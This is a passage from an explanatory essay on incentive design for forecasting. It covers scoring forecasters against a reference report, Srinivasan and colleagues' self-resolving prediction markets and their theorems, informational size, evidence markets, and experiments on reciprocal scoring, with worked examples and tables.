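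M is still the sum of ab / (ca + (1 − c)b), now taken over every combination of signals the reference might receive. With five signals and a starting belief of 50%, combinations where all five agree contribute 0.010, four-to-one splits contribute 0.105, and three-to-two splits contribute 0.370. M is therefore 0.485, and the best hidden report is 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.485, or 65.4%.

| Signals | M when the report is hidden | Best hidden report | M after the visible lie | Gain from the visible lie |
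|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 54.8% | 0.936 | 0.306 |
| 3 | 0.629 | 61.1% | 0.777 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 0.485 | 65.4% | 0.634 | 0.107 |
| 7 | 0.380 | 68.6% | 0.515 | 0.028 |
| 8 | 0.338 | 69.9% | 0.464 | −0.005 |
| 10 | 0.268 | 72.0% | 0.377 | −0.062 |
| 20 | 0.091 | 77.3% | 0.137 | −0.221 |

The visible lie costs the forecaster 0.311 however many signals the reference has, and moving the reference earns the forecaster 0.659 × M. The lie therefore stops paying once M drops below 0.472, which happens at the eighth signal.

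In the hidden example, no number of signals is enough to make honesty pay best. As the reference gets more signals, the best report approaches the honest report of 80% but never reaches it, and it takes thirty signals to come within one percentage point. The gain from shading shrinks faster, because it is roughly proportional to the square of the distance between the two reports. Shading raises the expected payment by 0.161 when the reference has one signal, by 0.058 when it has five, and by 0.002 when it has twenty.

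Nine 70% signals would also be enough to stop the forecaster in the appendix example from claiming 99% while believing 49%. But the reference in that example has much weaker signals, each of which changes the odds by only 1%, so it would need tens of thousands of them. A sponsor therefore has to measure the strength of the signals as well as count them.

### Measuring the overlap

Srinivasan and colleagues measure a signal's strength with the Bhattacharyya coefficient. The coefficient is a sum with one term for each value the signal can take. Each term is the square root of the product of two probabilities, that of the value if the answer is yes and that of the value if the answer is no. The coefficient is 1 if the signal's probabilities are the same under both answers, and 0 if no value is possible under both. For a signal that is right 70% of the time, it is 2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.917.

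The coefficients of independent signals multiply, so two 70% signals have a joint coefficient of 0.917², and k of them have 0.917^k. Srinivasan and colleagues require every signal to have a minimum strength δ, meaning a coefficient of at most 1 − δ, so k independent signals have a joint coefficient of at most (1 − δ)^k.

Their Theorem 1 uses this to limit the distance between the expected reference report and the honest belief. Each term of M has the denominator ca + (1 − c)b. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so this denominator is at least 2√(c(1 − c)ab). Substituting the smaller number gives

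M ≤ (1 − δ)^k / (2√(c(1 − c)))

With a starting belief of 50%, the right-hand side is (1 − δ)^k. For twenty signals that are each correct 70% of the time, it equals 0.175, about twice the true value of M.

If c is close to 0 or 1, the right-hand side is large, because a reference who starts out almost certain needs a lot of evidence to change their mind. To limit how extreme c can be relative to p, Srinivasan and colleagues introduce η, the lowest probability that any signal has under either answer. A signal can then multiply the odds by at most (1 − η)/η, and a false report can't be too far from the honest belief. Multiplying the bound on M by the distance between c and p gives Theorem 1:

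|E[r] − p| ≤ ¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)^k

In the hidden example, a forecaster who moves from 50% to 80% has a signal that is right 80% of the time, so η is 0.2 and the factor in front of (1 − δ)^k is 0.94. The theorem requires 53 signals to guarantee that the best report is within one percentage point of 80%, although 30 are enough.

Because the bound shrinks exponentially, only about eight more 70% signals are needed to halve it. Rare, strong evidence doesn't raise the required number much either. If η were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the same guarantee would take about 30 more signals. Weak signals make a bigger difference. Signals that are right 60% of the time have a coefficient of 0.980, and the sponsor needs more than four times as many of them. Srinivasan and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their plots, in which the required number depends much more on δ than on η or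 on the gain from lying that the sponsor will tolerate.

### When honesty is the single best report

A small distance between E[r] and p isn't quite enough to make honesty the best policy. The forecaster also has to lose more by misreporting than they gain by moving the reference. Rearranging the earlier formula for the gain, a lie q loses money if

|E[r] − p| < KL(p‖q) / |ln(q/(1 − q))|

The right-hand side could be tiny if q is very close to p. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore define τ, the granularity of a forecaster's signals, as the smallest gap between the log odds of any two different beliefs the forecaster could reach. In the visible example, a belief of 60% has odds of 1.5 and a belief of 90% has odds of 9, so τ is ln 6, or 1.79.

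Theorem 2 combines τ with Theorem 1. If y is the prior, honesty is strictly the best policy when

k > ln(L × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) / (8(η(1 − η)τ)²)) / (−ln(1 − δ))

where L = |ln(y/(1 − y)) + 2 ln((1 − η)/η)|

In the visible example, the evidence for 90% appears with probability 43% if the answer is yes and 11% if it is no, so η is 1/9. With δ taken from the reference's 70% signals, the formula gives 58.03. The theorem therefore requires the sponsor to find 59 signals to prevent the lie, although the lie already loses money with eight.

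The difference arises because the proof combines several worst cases that can't all happen together. It allows for a lie that costs as little as 0.063, but this one costs 0.311. It also allows the log odds of the false report to be 5.0, but they are 2.2. With eight signals, Theorem 1 allows the expected reference report to be up to 0.98 away from the honest belief, but it is 0.14 away.

The formula can also give too few signals. Suppose the prior is 9/58, or about 16%, and everyone has 70% signals, so that η is 0.3. L is then ln 1, or zero, which implies that any number of signals is enough. But a forecaster who believes 30% and is scored against a reference with one signal gains about 0.32 by claiming 7%. The proof mishandles priors below one half, where the largest possible log odds are negative. Taking the absolute value of ln(y/(1 − y)) before adding the other term corrects L. Another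 step assumes that all beliefs lie between η and 1 − η, which is guaranteed only when the prior is 50%. A sponsor who knows enough to use the formula can instead calculate the gain from each possible lie directly, which is safer and less demanding.

Theorem 2 also covers only reports that match one of the forecaster's possible signals. If the reference falls back on the prior after any other report, strict honesty fails however many signals the reference has. In the visible example with eight signals, a forecaster who believes 60% would gain about 0.017 by reporting 63.6%. The sponsor therefore has to know in advance which beliefs are possible and accept only those as reports.

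Restricting the list of reports also helps discourage hedging. In the same example, suppose the reference can't see the forecaster's report, and the forecaster must choose between 60% and 90%. A forecaster who believes 90% does better by reporting 60% if the reference has three signals or fewer. With four or more, honesty pays better whether the forecaster believes 60% or 90%.

### Beliefs that lie close together

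Real forecasters usually have more than two numbers to choose from. The closer together their possible beliefs are, the smaller τ is, and each halving of τ adds about sixteen 70% signals to the number in Theorem 2. If the forecaster's evidence could lead to any belief in a continuous range, τ is zero and no finite number of signals is enough.

The proof still holds, because a small enough exaggeration pays whenever M is above zero. If the reference has twenty signals, a forecaster who believes 60% and reports 61% gains about 0.0004 from moving the reference, more than the exaggeration costs. With forty signals, reporting 61% loses money, but reporting 60.1% is still slightly profitable.

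The sponsor can then only hope for approximate truthfulness, in which no forecaster can gain more than some small amount, ε, by misreporting. Theorem 3 provides a cap on the gain. Let Δ be E[r] − p, the distance between the expected reference report and the honest belief. The most a liar can earn is the payment for matching the expected reference report exactly, which lies on the convex curve of negative entropy. Between p and p + Δ, that curve can't rise by more than Δ times its slope at the far end:

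Gain ≤ Δ × ln((p + Δ)/(1 − p − Δ))

In the visible example with twenty signals, Δ is 0.041 and the cap is 0.024. The sponsor doesn't know p, so the published theorem replaces it with the most extreme belief that η and the prior allow. Srinivasan and colleagues then find numerically how small Δ must be to keep the gain below ε, and use Theorem 1 to find k.

The proof covers visible reports that are too high, and a sponsor can cover those that are too low by swapping the two answers. It doesn't cover hidden reports, because it relies on an honest forecaster expecting the reference to agree. For hidden reports, the gain from shading is KL(E[r]‖p), which also goes to zero as M goes to zero.

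A forecaster who gains little by misreporting may still misreport by a lot. Suppose a forecaster believes 60%, the reference has eight signals, and the reference would believe any report up to 90%. The forecaster's best report is roughly 72%, which raises the expected payment by only 0.008. A sponsor who had set ε at 0.01 would count this as approximately truthful, yet receive a forecast about 12 percentage points too high. With twenty signals, the best report is about 61%. A sponsor who cares about the forecasts themselves should check how far the best report is from the honest one, as well as how much it gains.

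### Signals that share an error

Theorem 1 multiplies the signals' coefficients together, which is correct only if the reference's signals are independent given the answer. Suppose the reference consults many analysts who all rely on the same survey, which the forecaster hasn't seen and which points to the right answer 70% of the time. The reference can't learn more from the analysts than the survey contains, however many there are, so M can't fall below its value for one 70% signal. In the hidden example the best report never rises above 54.8%, and in the visible example the lie always gains at least 0.306.

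A better survey would help only up to a point. In both examples, eight analysts with separate 70% signals would do better than any number who shared a survey that was right 90% of the time.

Statisticians have studied the same problem in pooling expert estimates. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. For example, if all the sources are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.2, the average of k estimates is as precise as the average of k/(1 + 0.2(k − 1)) independent ones. A hundred such sources are equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than five. Clemen and Winkler also find that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly.

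Forecasters who read the same newspapers and use the same models are likely to share errors, so a sponsor who judges the reference by the number of forecasters behind it will overestimate how much information it contains. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that independence may fail when people differ in effort or expertise. They suggest that signals might be independent only after conditioning on effort and expertise as well as the outcome, and leave that case for later work.

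Dependence can also make signals more valuable together than apart, which is the opposite of informational substitutes. McLean and Postlewaite's *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility* (1999) gives an example with two equally likely states and four people who each see *a* or *b*. In one state, either all four see *a* or exactly one does. In the other, either all four see *b* or exactly one does. Nobody learns anything from their own signal, but the four signals together reveal the state. If everyone has seen *a* and one person claims to have seen *b*, the pooled evidence points to the wrong state with certainty, even though the other three report honestly.

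### Informational size

The idea of making one person's report unimportant is older than self-resolving markets. McLean and Postlewaite (2002), in the published version of the same paper, study an economy in which people trade goods whose value depends on something nobody observes. Each trader has a private signal about it and may gain by misreporting that signal. They show that the conflict between honest reporting and efficient trade becomes arbitrarily small if each trader's signal adds little enough to what the other traders' signals reveal.

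The 1999 version defines a trader's informational size by how much a lie could move the pooled estimate if everyone else were honest. It is the smallest number ε such that, whatever the trader saw and whatever they claim, the chance of moving the estimated probabilities by more than ε is at most ε. A trader with excellent evidence can still have a small informational size if other people's signals already settle the question.

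One of their examples has three sellers, each with one unit of a good. The good is worth 20 to a seller and 23 to a buyer in the high state, and 4 and 7 in the low state. The states are equally likely, and only the sellers have signals, so they have a reason to claim that the state is high. The mechanism takes a majority vote of the sellers' reported signals to estimate the state, then pays each seller as follows:

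| Seller's report | Majority says high | Majority says low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 22 | 5 |
| Low | 21 | 6 |

A seller who has seen a low signal gains 16 by lying if the other two disagree, because their report then decides the vote. If the other two both report low, lying costs the seller 1. With three sellers, honesty pays only if each signal is right more than about 97% of the time. With more sellers, the same payments work for weaker signals. If each signal is right 70% of the time, 25 sellers are enough but 23 are not.

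McLean and Postlewaite's general theorem compares two quantities that resemble M and τ. A trader's informational size must be small relative to how much beliefs differ from one signal to another. If two signals lead to nearly the same belief, the mechanism can impose only a tiny expected penalty for reporting one as the other, so the trader's informational size must be tiny too. They note that continuous signals make this condition much harder to meet, for the same reason that τ falls to zero in the forecasting problem.

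In another of their examples, three traders see the same signal, which makes one state 70% likely and the other 30%. Nobody learns the true state, but a single liar contradicts the other two and the mechanism can cancel the trade, so redundant evidence is enough to keep traders honest. A later paper, *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility with Aggregate Uncertainty*, studies such cases, where uncertainty remains after everyone has pooled their information. In the forecasting problem, however, the sponsor needs a reference whose evidence comes close to settling the question, because M falls to zero only when the evidence settles it.

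Srinivasan and colleagues also point out that the traders care about the unobserved state because it determines what their goods are worth, whereas forecasters paid for agreement care only about the payment. Giving the reference more signals therefore doesn't remove the uninformative equilibria.

A very well-informed person is a problem in both settings. McLean and Postlewaite imagine a large economy in which one trader knows the state perfectly and everyone else has a noisy signal. This trader is informationally large, because their report alone determines the estimate. But the others' signals together identify the state almost perfectly, so a mediator can ignore the trader's report and still arrange nearly efficient trades. A sponsor paying for forecasts usually can't ignore the best-informed forecaster, because that forecaster's evidence may be exactly what the sponsor wants to buy.

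## Can a prediction market run on this repair?

A sponsor who wants to score forecasters against a well-informed reference has to find one. In the self-resolving prediction market that Srinivasan and colleagues published at EC 2025, the last forecaster to report becomes the reference. A market is self-resolving if it pays out according to something inside the market rather than an outside event. Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) tested an earlier kind experimentally in *Self-resolving information markets*.

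The market has four rules:

1. Forecasters report in turn, and each sees all the earlier reports.
2. After each report, the market stops with a fixed probability.
3. The last k forecasters get a flat fee.
4. The sponsor scores everyone else against the final report.

When forecasters report in turn, each can add evidence to what earlier forecasters have revealed. An honest final report combines everybody's evidence, so the sponsor can use it as both the forecast and the reference.

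The last k forecasters get a flat fee because too few people report after them for any reference to have k signals that they lack. Because the fee doesn't depend on their report, it at least gives them no reason to lie. The market stops at random, so they don't know that they are among the last k. If they knew, they would have no financial reason to think hard, and the very last forecaster would know that their report determined everyone else's payment.

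Suppose the sponsor needs a k of 8 and wants to score about twenty people. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest a stopping probability of 1/(20 + 8), which gives an average of 28 reports. Each forecaster has a 3.6% chance of being last and a 25% chance of receiving the flat fee. A quarter of these markets stop by the eighth report, in which case the sponsor scores nobody.

### Paying for improvement

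The sponsor doesn't use the cross-entropy payment by itself. It uses a market scoring rule, a type of payment devised by the economist Robin Hanson, which pays forecasters for improving on the previous report. If the previous report was y, the forecaster receives

Payment = r ln(q/y) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − y))

This is the cross-entropy payment for the new report q minus what the previous report y would have earned against the same reference. A forecaster who repeats the previous report earns nothing, and one who makes the forecast worse owes the sponsor money.

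The rule also limits the sponsor's costs. In the total of the scored payments, each report's score is added once and subtracted once, so all the scores cancel except the first and last in the chain. If the market starts at 50%, this total can't exceed 0.693, however many people take part. The sponsor also has to pay the k flat fees.

Forecasters can trade shares instead of stating probabilities. They buy "yes" shares from an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises its price as people buy. With one choice of settings, a trader who pushes the price from 50% to 80% buys 138.6 shares for $91.63. If the final report is 80%, each share pays 80 cents and the trader profits by $19.27. In an ordinary prediction market, each share would have paid a dollar or nothing.

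### The lie changes direction

If a forecaster can't influence r, subtracting the previous report's score doesn't change their best report. But a forecaster who can move the reference away from y also lowers the score that the sponsor subtracts. The gain from a lie becomes

Gain = M(q − p)[ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(y/(1 − y))] − KL(p‖q)

Perfect agreement on r now pays KL(r‖y), which is zero when r equals the previous price y and rises as r moves away from y in either direction. This curve has the same curvature as negative entropy, but its lowest point is at y instead of 50%. Forecasters therefore have an incentive to exaggerate how far their evidence moves the price, even if this brings their report closer to 50%.

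For example, suppose the previous price is 90% and a forecaster has evidence that lowers their belief to 70%. Other evidence could have led to 50%, 80% or 95%, so the reference would believe any of those reports. The reference has one signal that is right 70% of the time. Compared with honestly reporting 70%, the forecaster can expect:

| False report | Gain under the cross-entropy payment | Gain under the market scoring rule |
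|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.082 | 0.287 |
| 80% | 0.095 | −0.100 |

When the previous price is 50%, the two rules give the same incentive to lie. In the appendix example from Srinivasan and colleagues, an honest forecaster moves the price only from 50% to 49% and expects to earn about 0.0002, while claiming 99% earns about 0.637.

At other prices, the market rule can make a particular lie more or less profitable. In the earlier example with a prior of 70%, a forecaster who believed 60% gained 0.306 by claiming 90%. If the previous price is 70%, the market rule cuts that gain to 0.068. The lie then loses money if the reference has four signals instead of eight.

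Srinivasan and colleagues adapt their two guarantees to this rule. Theorem 4 gives the number of signals needed for strict honesty. It has the same form as Theorem 2, but ln((1 − η)/η) replaces L, so the prior no longer appears. In the 60% and 90% example, it requires 48 signals instead of 59. Theorem 5 limits the gain from lying when the sponsor doesn't know how close together the forecasters' possible beliefs are.

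Theorem 4 would let the sponsor choose one k for the whole market, but its proof assumes that beliefs stay between η and 1 − η. A market that collects a lot of evidence will leave that range. Suppose the price starts at 50% and everyone has a signal that is right 70% of the time. Theorem 4 then requires six signals. Once favourable signals outnumber unfavourable ones by six, the price is 99.4%. If the next forecaster also has a favourable signal, they expect to earn 0.0013 by reporting it and 0.0020 by claiming the opposite, which lowers the price to 98.6%. This is true even though the reference will have six more signals, as Theorem 4 requires.

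With these signals, no fixed k removes the problem at every price, because M approaches 1 as the price approaches 0 or 1. The approximate guarantee still holds, so a large enough k keeps the gain from lying small at every price. Srinivasan and colleagues also point out that a sponsor has little practical need for more forecasts when the probability is that close to 0 or 1.

### Two separate markets

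The sponsor could instead run two markets on the same question, hide each market's reports from the other, and score the forecasters in each against a reference forecaster in the other market. Forecasters can't mislead a reference forecaster who never sees their reports, but they again have an incentive to hedge.

The hedging can be severe because the reference starts from the original prior, not from the latest price in the forecaster's own market. Suppose both markets start at 50%, earlier reports have raised the price in the forecaster's market to 90%, and the forecaster's evidence justifies 95%. If the reference in the other market has eight 70% signals, the forecaster's best report is about 80%, which lowers the price by ten points even though the evidence supports raising it. With twenty signals, the best report is 91%.

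With enough signals, a single market and a pair of markets both work, and Srinivasan and colleagues see no deep theoretical difference between the incentives in the two designs. They prefer a single market because two markets split the evidence, so neither final price reflects all of it.

### Honest and dishonest equilibria

The main result, Theorem 6, is that honesty is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of the single market. At every point in the market, each forecaster's strategy is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs follow from Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Here, everyone reports honestly and assumes that earlier forecasters did too. Theorem 6 describes the equilibrium as strict if the sponsor takes k from Theorem 4, so that claim has the same difficulty at extreme prices. If the sponsor takes k from Theorem 5 instead, nobody can gain more than a chosen small amount by lying.

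Under the market rule, forecasters can't profit from an impossible report that the reference ignores, though they could under the cross-entropy payment. A reference who ignores the report starts from the previous price, so the forecaster expects the reference's answer to be closer to that price than the forecaster's own belief is. Even a report that exactly matches this expected answer earns less than an honest one.

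The market also has uninformative equilibria (Theorem 7), such as everyone reporting 99%. The first forecaster is paid for moving the price to 99%, and the other scored forecasters earn zero. Forecasters with useful evidence would expect to earn more if everyone reported honestly, so Srinivasan and colleagues argue that this equilibrium has little appeal.

That argument is weaker if the forecasters can share their winnings. Moving the price from 50% to 99% earns the first forecaster 0.637. An honest group whose evidence leads to a final price of 90% would earn at most 0.368 in total. The group could therefore earn more by agreeing on 99% in advance and dividing the first forecaster's payment.

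Forecasters could also all swap "yes" and "no" (Theorem 9), but they would be very unlikely to coordinate on this without discussing it.

A rolling reference, which scores each forecaster against the person k places later instead of the final one, would let the sponsor pay people sooner but creates a more serious problem. If k is even, forecasters can alternate between 0% and 100% (Theorem 8). Each then agrees perfectly with their reference and improves as much as possible on the previous report, which earns an infinite payment. Even if the sponsor allowed only reports from 1% to 99%, every scored forecaster after the first would earn about 4.50, and the total would grow with the number of forecasters. Using one final reference prevents this because the scores cancel. The sponsor could also choose references at random or keep k secret.

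### People who care about the answer

These results assume that forecasters care only about their payments. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets*, Peter McCluskey (2024) considers manipulators who want the market to reach a particular answer. In an ordinary market, other traders can profit by correcting a manipulated price, because the market eventually pays out according to the truth. In a market that pays out at its own price, traders can't rely on that profit.

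McCluskey thinks the random stop is an important improvement. If five of fifty forecasters are manipulators, the chance that one of them makes the final report is one in ten. Manipulation becomes expensive if the market attracts many honest forecasters.

A manipulator who reports earlier can still distort the final report, because honest forecasters believe the reports before theirs. Suppose the price is 70% and a manipulator has a favourable 70% signal, which justifies a belief of 84%. If the manipulator claims an unfavourable signal and reports 50%, the odds in every later report will be too low by a factor of 5.4. A final report that should have been 95% will be 78%. If the reference has eight signals, this lie lowers the manipulator's expected payment by 0.16. It would have lowered it by 0.26 in a market scored against the real outcome, where the lie couldn't have moved the target.

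McCluskey also doubts that forecasters will be honest if they are certain that the final report will decide their payment. Honesty is more plausible if there is even a very small chance that the truth will come out. McCluskey thinks these markets are best suited to questions on which evidence accumulates without becoming conclusive. One example is whether a social media site in spring 2020 should have suppressed claims that COVID came from a laboratory leak. A forecaster today would know more about this than one in 2020, so paying forecasters then to predict today's estimate would have been useful.

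Another option is to let someone other than the forecasters decide the answer. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman and colleagues, 2017) has a group of arbiters vote on it and pays them by peer prediction, using trading fees. The arbiters may own shares in the market, but the paper gives conditions under which they still vote truthfully.

### Open entry and different priors

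Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, want a market that rewards people for explaining their reasoning. Such a market must decide whether one claim is relevant to another, which no outside event will settle. They see the self-resolving market as a possible solution, but they worry about several of its assumptions, including that each person takes part only once.

An open market without verified identities can't ensure that the last k trades came from k different people. One person could report a false 90%, then use other accounts to make the next k trades without adding any evidence. If the market stopped there, the reference would contain no new information. In the example where a forecaster believes 60% and the previous price is 70%, the forecaster would gain 0.094 from this lie however large k was.

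People could also open extra accounts just to collect the flat fee. An account that repeats the latest price earns zero if the sponsor scores it and the fee if it is among the last k, so it can't lose money.

Brown and McCormick also worry about traders who start with different priors. They imagine two groups, each with a shared prior, that dismiss each other's reports as noise. The price would move back and forth between the two groups' views. But if the final forecaster came from the first group, the sponsor would score everyone by that group's prior, and members of the second group would have done better to predict that prior. Ignoring the other group is therefore not an equilibrium, and they conclude that the market isn't generally truthful when priors differ. They leave open how much disagreement it could tolerate. For a question such as the effect of mask mandates, differing priors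 could matter more than the choice of k.

### Effort and risk

Srinivasan and colleagues leave risk aversion and the effort of gathering evidence for later work. Effort is a problem because the market rule pays less for evidence once the price is close to 0% or 100%. An honest forecaster with a 70% signal earns 0.082 on average when the price is 50%, but only 0.010 when it is 97%. Ordinary prediction markets also pay less near certainty, but they don't need later traders to supply the reference. If forecasters stop doing research near the end of a self-resolving market, the reference will lack the evidence that gives earlier forecasters a reason to be honest.

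Peker's *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* accounts for the effort of getting a signal in a simpler market for yes/no questions. Participants answer the question and then buy or sell one share, whose value is the proportion of people who answer "yes". The price is the proportion everyone expected beforehand, which would be 65 cents in the earlier product example. A pleased customer expects 71% of people to be pleased and can make about 6 cents by buying, while a disappointed customer expects 54% and can make about 11 cents by selling. The sponsor can reward effort by increasing these amounts, but has to know the expected proportion in advance.

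Under the market rule, risk-averse forecasters will move their reports toward the previous report instead of toward 50%, because repeating the previous report pays zero whatever the reference turns out to be. They will reveal less of their evidence, and later forecasters who take their reports at face value will underestimate that evidence.

### Resolving a market by chat or by evidence

The self-resolving market also depends on forecasters being able to infer each other's evidence from their probabilities. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) shows how this can fail. Suppose something has three equally likely explanations. One expert has ruled out the second and another has ruled out the third, so both now give the first a probability of 50%. If people assume both experts ruled out the same explanation, the group will stay at 50%, even though the combined evidence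 proves the first explanation right.

Osipov and Osipov therefore add a chat to a play-money market. When trading ends, a random draw decides the result, using the final price as the probability of "yes". Participants receive real rewards in proportion to the play money they end up with. Osipov and Osipov argue that the organiser can easily bring such a market to an equilibrium in which experts share their evidence in the chat and trade as if the truth would decide the result.

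*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) makes the result depend on the evidence, not on anyone's final forecast. Its main example is a market on which of two language models is better at some task. Traders can submit test questions with correct answers, state the probability that each model will win, or do both. After a fixed number of questions, the market counts how many each model got right and draws the winner at random, giving the model with more correct answers a better chance.

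A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more accurate model. If one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the other 60, the first has an 88% chance of winning at a temperature of 0.1 and a 55% chance at a temperature of 1. A higher temperature makes it harder to influence the draw by withholding evidence. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader who holds ten of the hundred questions can change either model's chance by at most five percentage points at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, their limit is fifty points.

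The sponsor therefore has to make the draw less informative to keep traders honest. Hossain and colleagues reply that the sponsor can ignore the draw and use the test questions directly. But traders' probabilities then become less useful, because traders are paid to predict the draw. A trader who is sure the first model is better should still report 55% if that is its chance of winning.

Traders can also earn money from evidence without risking a loss. The market uses a version of Hanson's rule in which the stakes shrink as good evidence accumulates. If a trader repeats the current price and submits a useful question, the market pays them for reducing the stakes. The payment is largest when the price is most uncertain. In the self-resolving market, by contrast, evidence that doesn't change the forecaster's probability earns nothing.

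Hossain and colleagues assume that traders already have their evidence, so they don't model the cost of finding it. Their proof covers withheld evidence but not fabricated evidence. To catch fabrication, they propose having a language model check each submission and letting traders stake money to dispute its decisions. They considered using peer prediction for these checks, but its guarantees don't hold when the people checking the evidence are also trading on the result.

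## Do people paid for agreement behave as the theory says?

In several experiments, people paid for agreement have forecast about as accurately as people paid for being right. This doesn't show that they were honest, because a group's average can stay the same when its members misreport their beliefs. If half of a group believes 80% and the other half believes 20%, but they hedge by reporting 55% and 45%, the average is still 50%. An experimenter has to know what a forecaster believes to tell whether the forecaster is being dishonest, and few of these experiments were designed to find out.

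### Guessing what superforecasters will say

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested their version of payment for agreement, which they call reciprocal scoring, on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. For each quantity, they gave a central forecast and four other percentiles to show how uncertain they were.

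Everyone earned $5, and five people in each of three randomly chosen groups could win $100. In one group, the prizes went to the most accurate forecasters. In another, they went to those who came closest to the average forecasts of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In the third, they went to people drawn by lot. The table shows each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

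| Basis for the prize | People | Error of central forecasts | Error of all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Luck | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |

The central forecasts of the accuracy and matching groups were about equally accurate, and both groups beat the lottery group. The accuracy group did significantly better when all five percentiles were scored together. But that score adds up the squared distances between each percentile and the actual outcome, which is a flaw because a forecaster does best by giving the same number five times. The accuracy group's typical range was narrower than the matching group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two. Narrower ranges would have improved its score whether or not they reflected what the forecasters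 believed.

Participants and superforecasters couldn't see each other's forecasts, so the theory predicts that participants would hedge toward the prior, but only very slightly. Participants had about five minutes to research each question, starting from a link to public data, and could reasonably assume that the superforecasters knew everything they knew and more. When the reference is that well informed, the best report is close to the honest one. The instructions also told participants that being as accurate as possible was the best way to win. They may simply have followed this advice, and the experiment didn't record their honest beliefs to compare with their reports.

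Lehmann points out that predicting a panel of experts differs from the core idea of reciprocal scoring, in which two similar groups predict each other. Lehmann also describes two related studies. Atanasov and colleagues (2025) asked for forecasts of unlikely events and scored them against a combination of other people's forecasts. Compared with no incentive, this improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. Court and colleagues (2018) paid people more for box-office forecasts closer to the group's median. These forecasts beat random guessing but were much less accurate than the same people's forecasts on other questions, which were scored against the real outcome. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty, so the payment may not explain the gap.

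### Two teams forecasting a pandemic

Karger and colleagues used two similar teams of about a dozen forecasters each in the 2020 tournament that included the mask-mandate question. The teams spent two weeks estimating the effects of eleven policies and two combinations of them. After four days, forecasters could see their teammates' forecasts and arguments, but the other team's forecasts stayed hidden, so this design also creates an incentive to hedge.

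The teams ranked the policies similarly by the number of lives they would save in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that the method produces stable estimates. But they were paying the teams to converge, and both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news stories. The forecasters were also too optimistic about the epidemic. Their median estimate for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and they typically gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

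Nineteen forecasters answered an anonymous survey afterwards. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said they sometimes hadn't, by about 15% on average. They could give more than one reason:

| Reason for reporting something else | Forecasters |
|---|---|
| Their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate | 7 |
| They could see patterns in how forecasters would respond | 5 |
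| The other team might be biased in a certain direction | 4 |
| They might have information that the other team lacked | 3 |

The last reason is the one the theory gives for hedging, so the survey is some of the most direct evidence that forecasters respond to this incentive. However, it relies on a few people's memories and doesn't record which way they moved their reports.

Karger and colleagues anticipated this problem. They imagine a forecaster who has read an article in an uncommon language and ignores it because the other team probably hasn't seen it. They propose large teams that share information freely. If each of fifty people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.5%.

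Whether the other team's members share their evidence matters as well as the team's size. Suppose the prior is 50%, a forecaster believes 80%, and the other team has hundreds of members, each with a separate signal that is right 70% of the time. If the members pool their evidence, they will almost certainly find the right answer, and the forecaster's best report is very nearly 80%. If each member instead reports honestly from their own signal alone, the team's median will be 70% when the answer is yes and 30% when it is no. The forecaster's best report is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%, or 62%. If the sponsor uses the team's mean instead of its median, the best report is 55%, the same as for a single reference with one signal.

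Karger and colleagues also argue formally that reciprocal scoring produces honest forecasts. In their model, forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize, and each receives a noisy signal of some quantity. But the model assumes that every possible value is equally likely beforehand, so forecasters have no shared starting estimate to hedge toward. If we add one, they hedge again. Suppose everyone starts from an estimate of 300,000 deaths, and a forecaster gets a signal of 400,000 that is as reliable as the starting estimate. The honest forecast is 350,000. If all forecasters care equally about the truth and about matching the group's average, the equilibrium report is about 333,000. If they care only about matching, it is 300,000.

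Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose using reciprocal scoring for forecasts about threats to humanity's survival, with top forecasters predicting each other's judgments of long-range scenarios and of policies to reduce the risks. They argue that even modest improvements to forecasts one to five years ahead would have enormous expected value. Questions about existential risk would test the method harder than questions about the price of oil did, because participants would share less public data and have less reason to trust the reference to be accurate.

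### Trick or treat

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, ran an experiment in which they knew each participant's private signal, so they could see who lied. Players on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, imagined they were children visiting a house on Halloween. Either 20% or 70% of the house's sweets were M&M's, with equal probability, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet and reported its kind to a clown, who paid them according to how their report compared with those of the others in their group.

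Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't see each other's current reports, but they saw a summary of the reports from earlier rounds. Everyone received $1 plus their average payment per round. Gao, Mao and colleagues tried four payment rules, and honesty was an equilibrium under each of them:

| Payment rule | Average payment if all are honest | Payment if all give the same answer | Games that ended in honesty | Games that ended in fixed answers |
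|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on M&M's pays $1.50, agreeing on gummy bears $1.20 | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 5% or fewer | About 46% all said "M&M's" |
| Agreeing on either pays $1.50 | $0.98 | $1.50 | Under 4% | 36% all said "gummy bears" |
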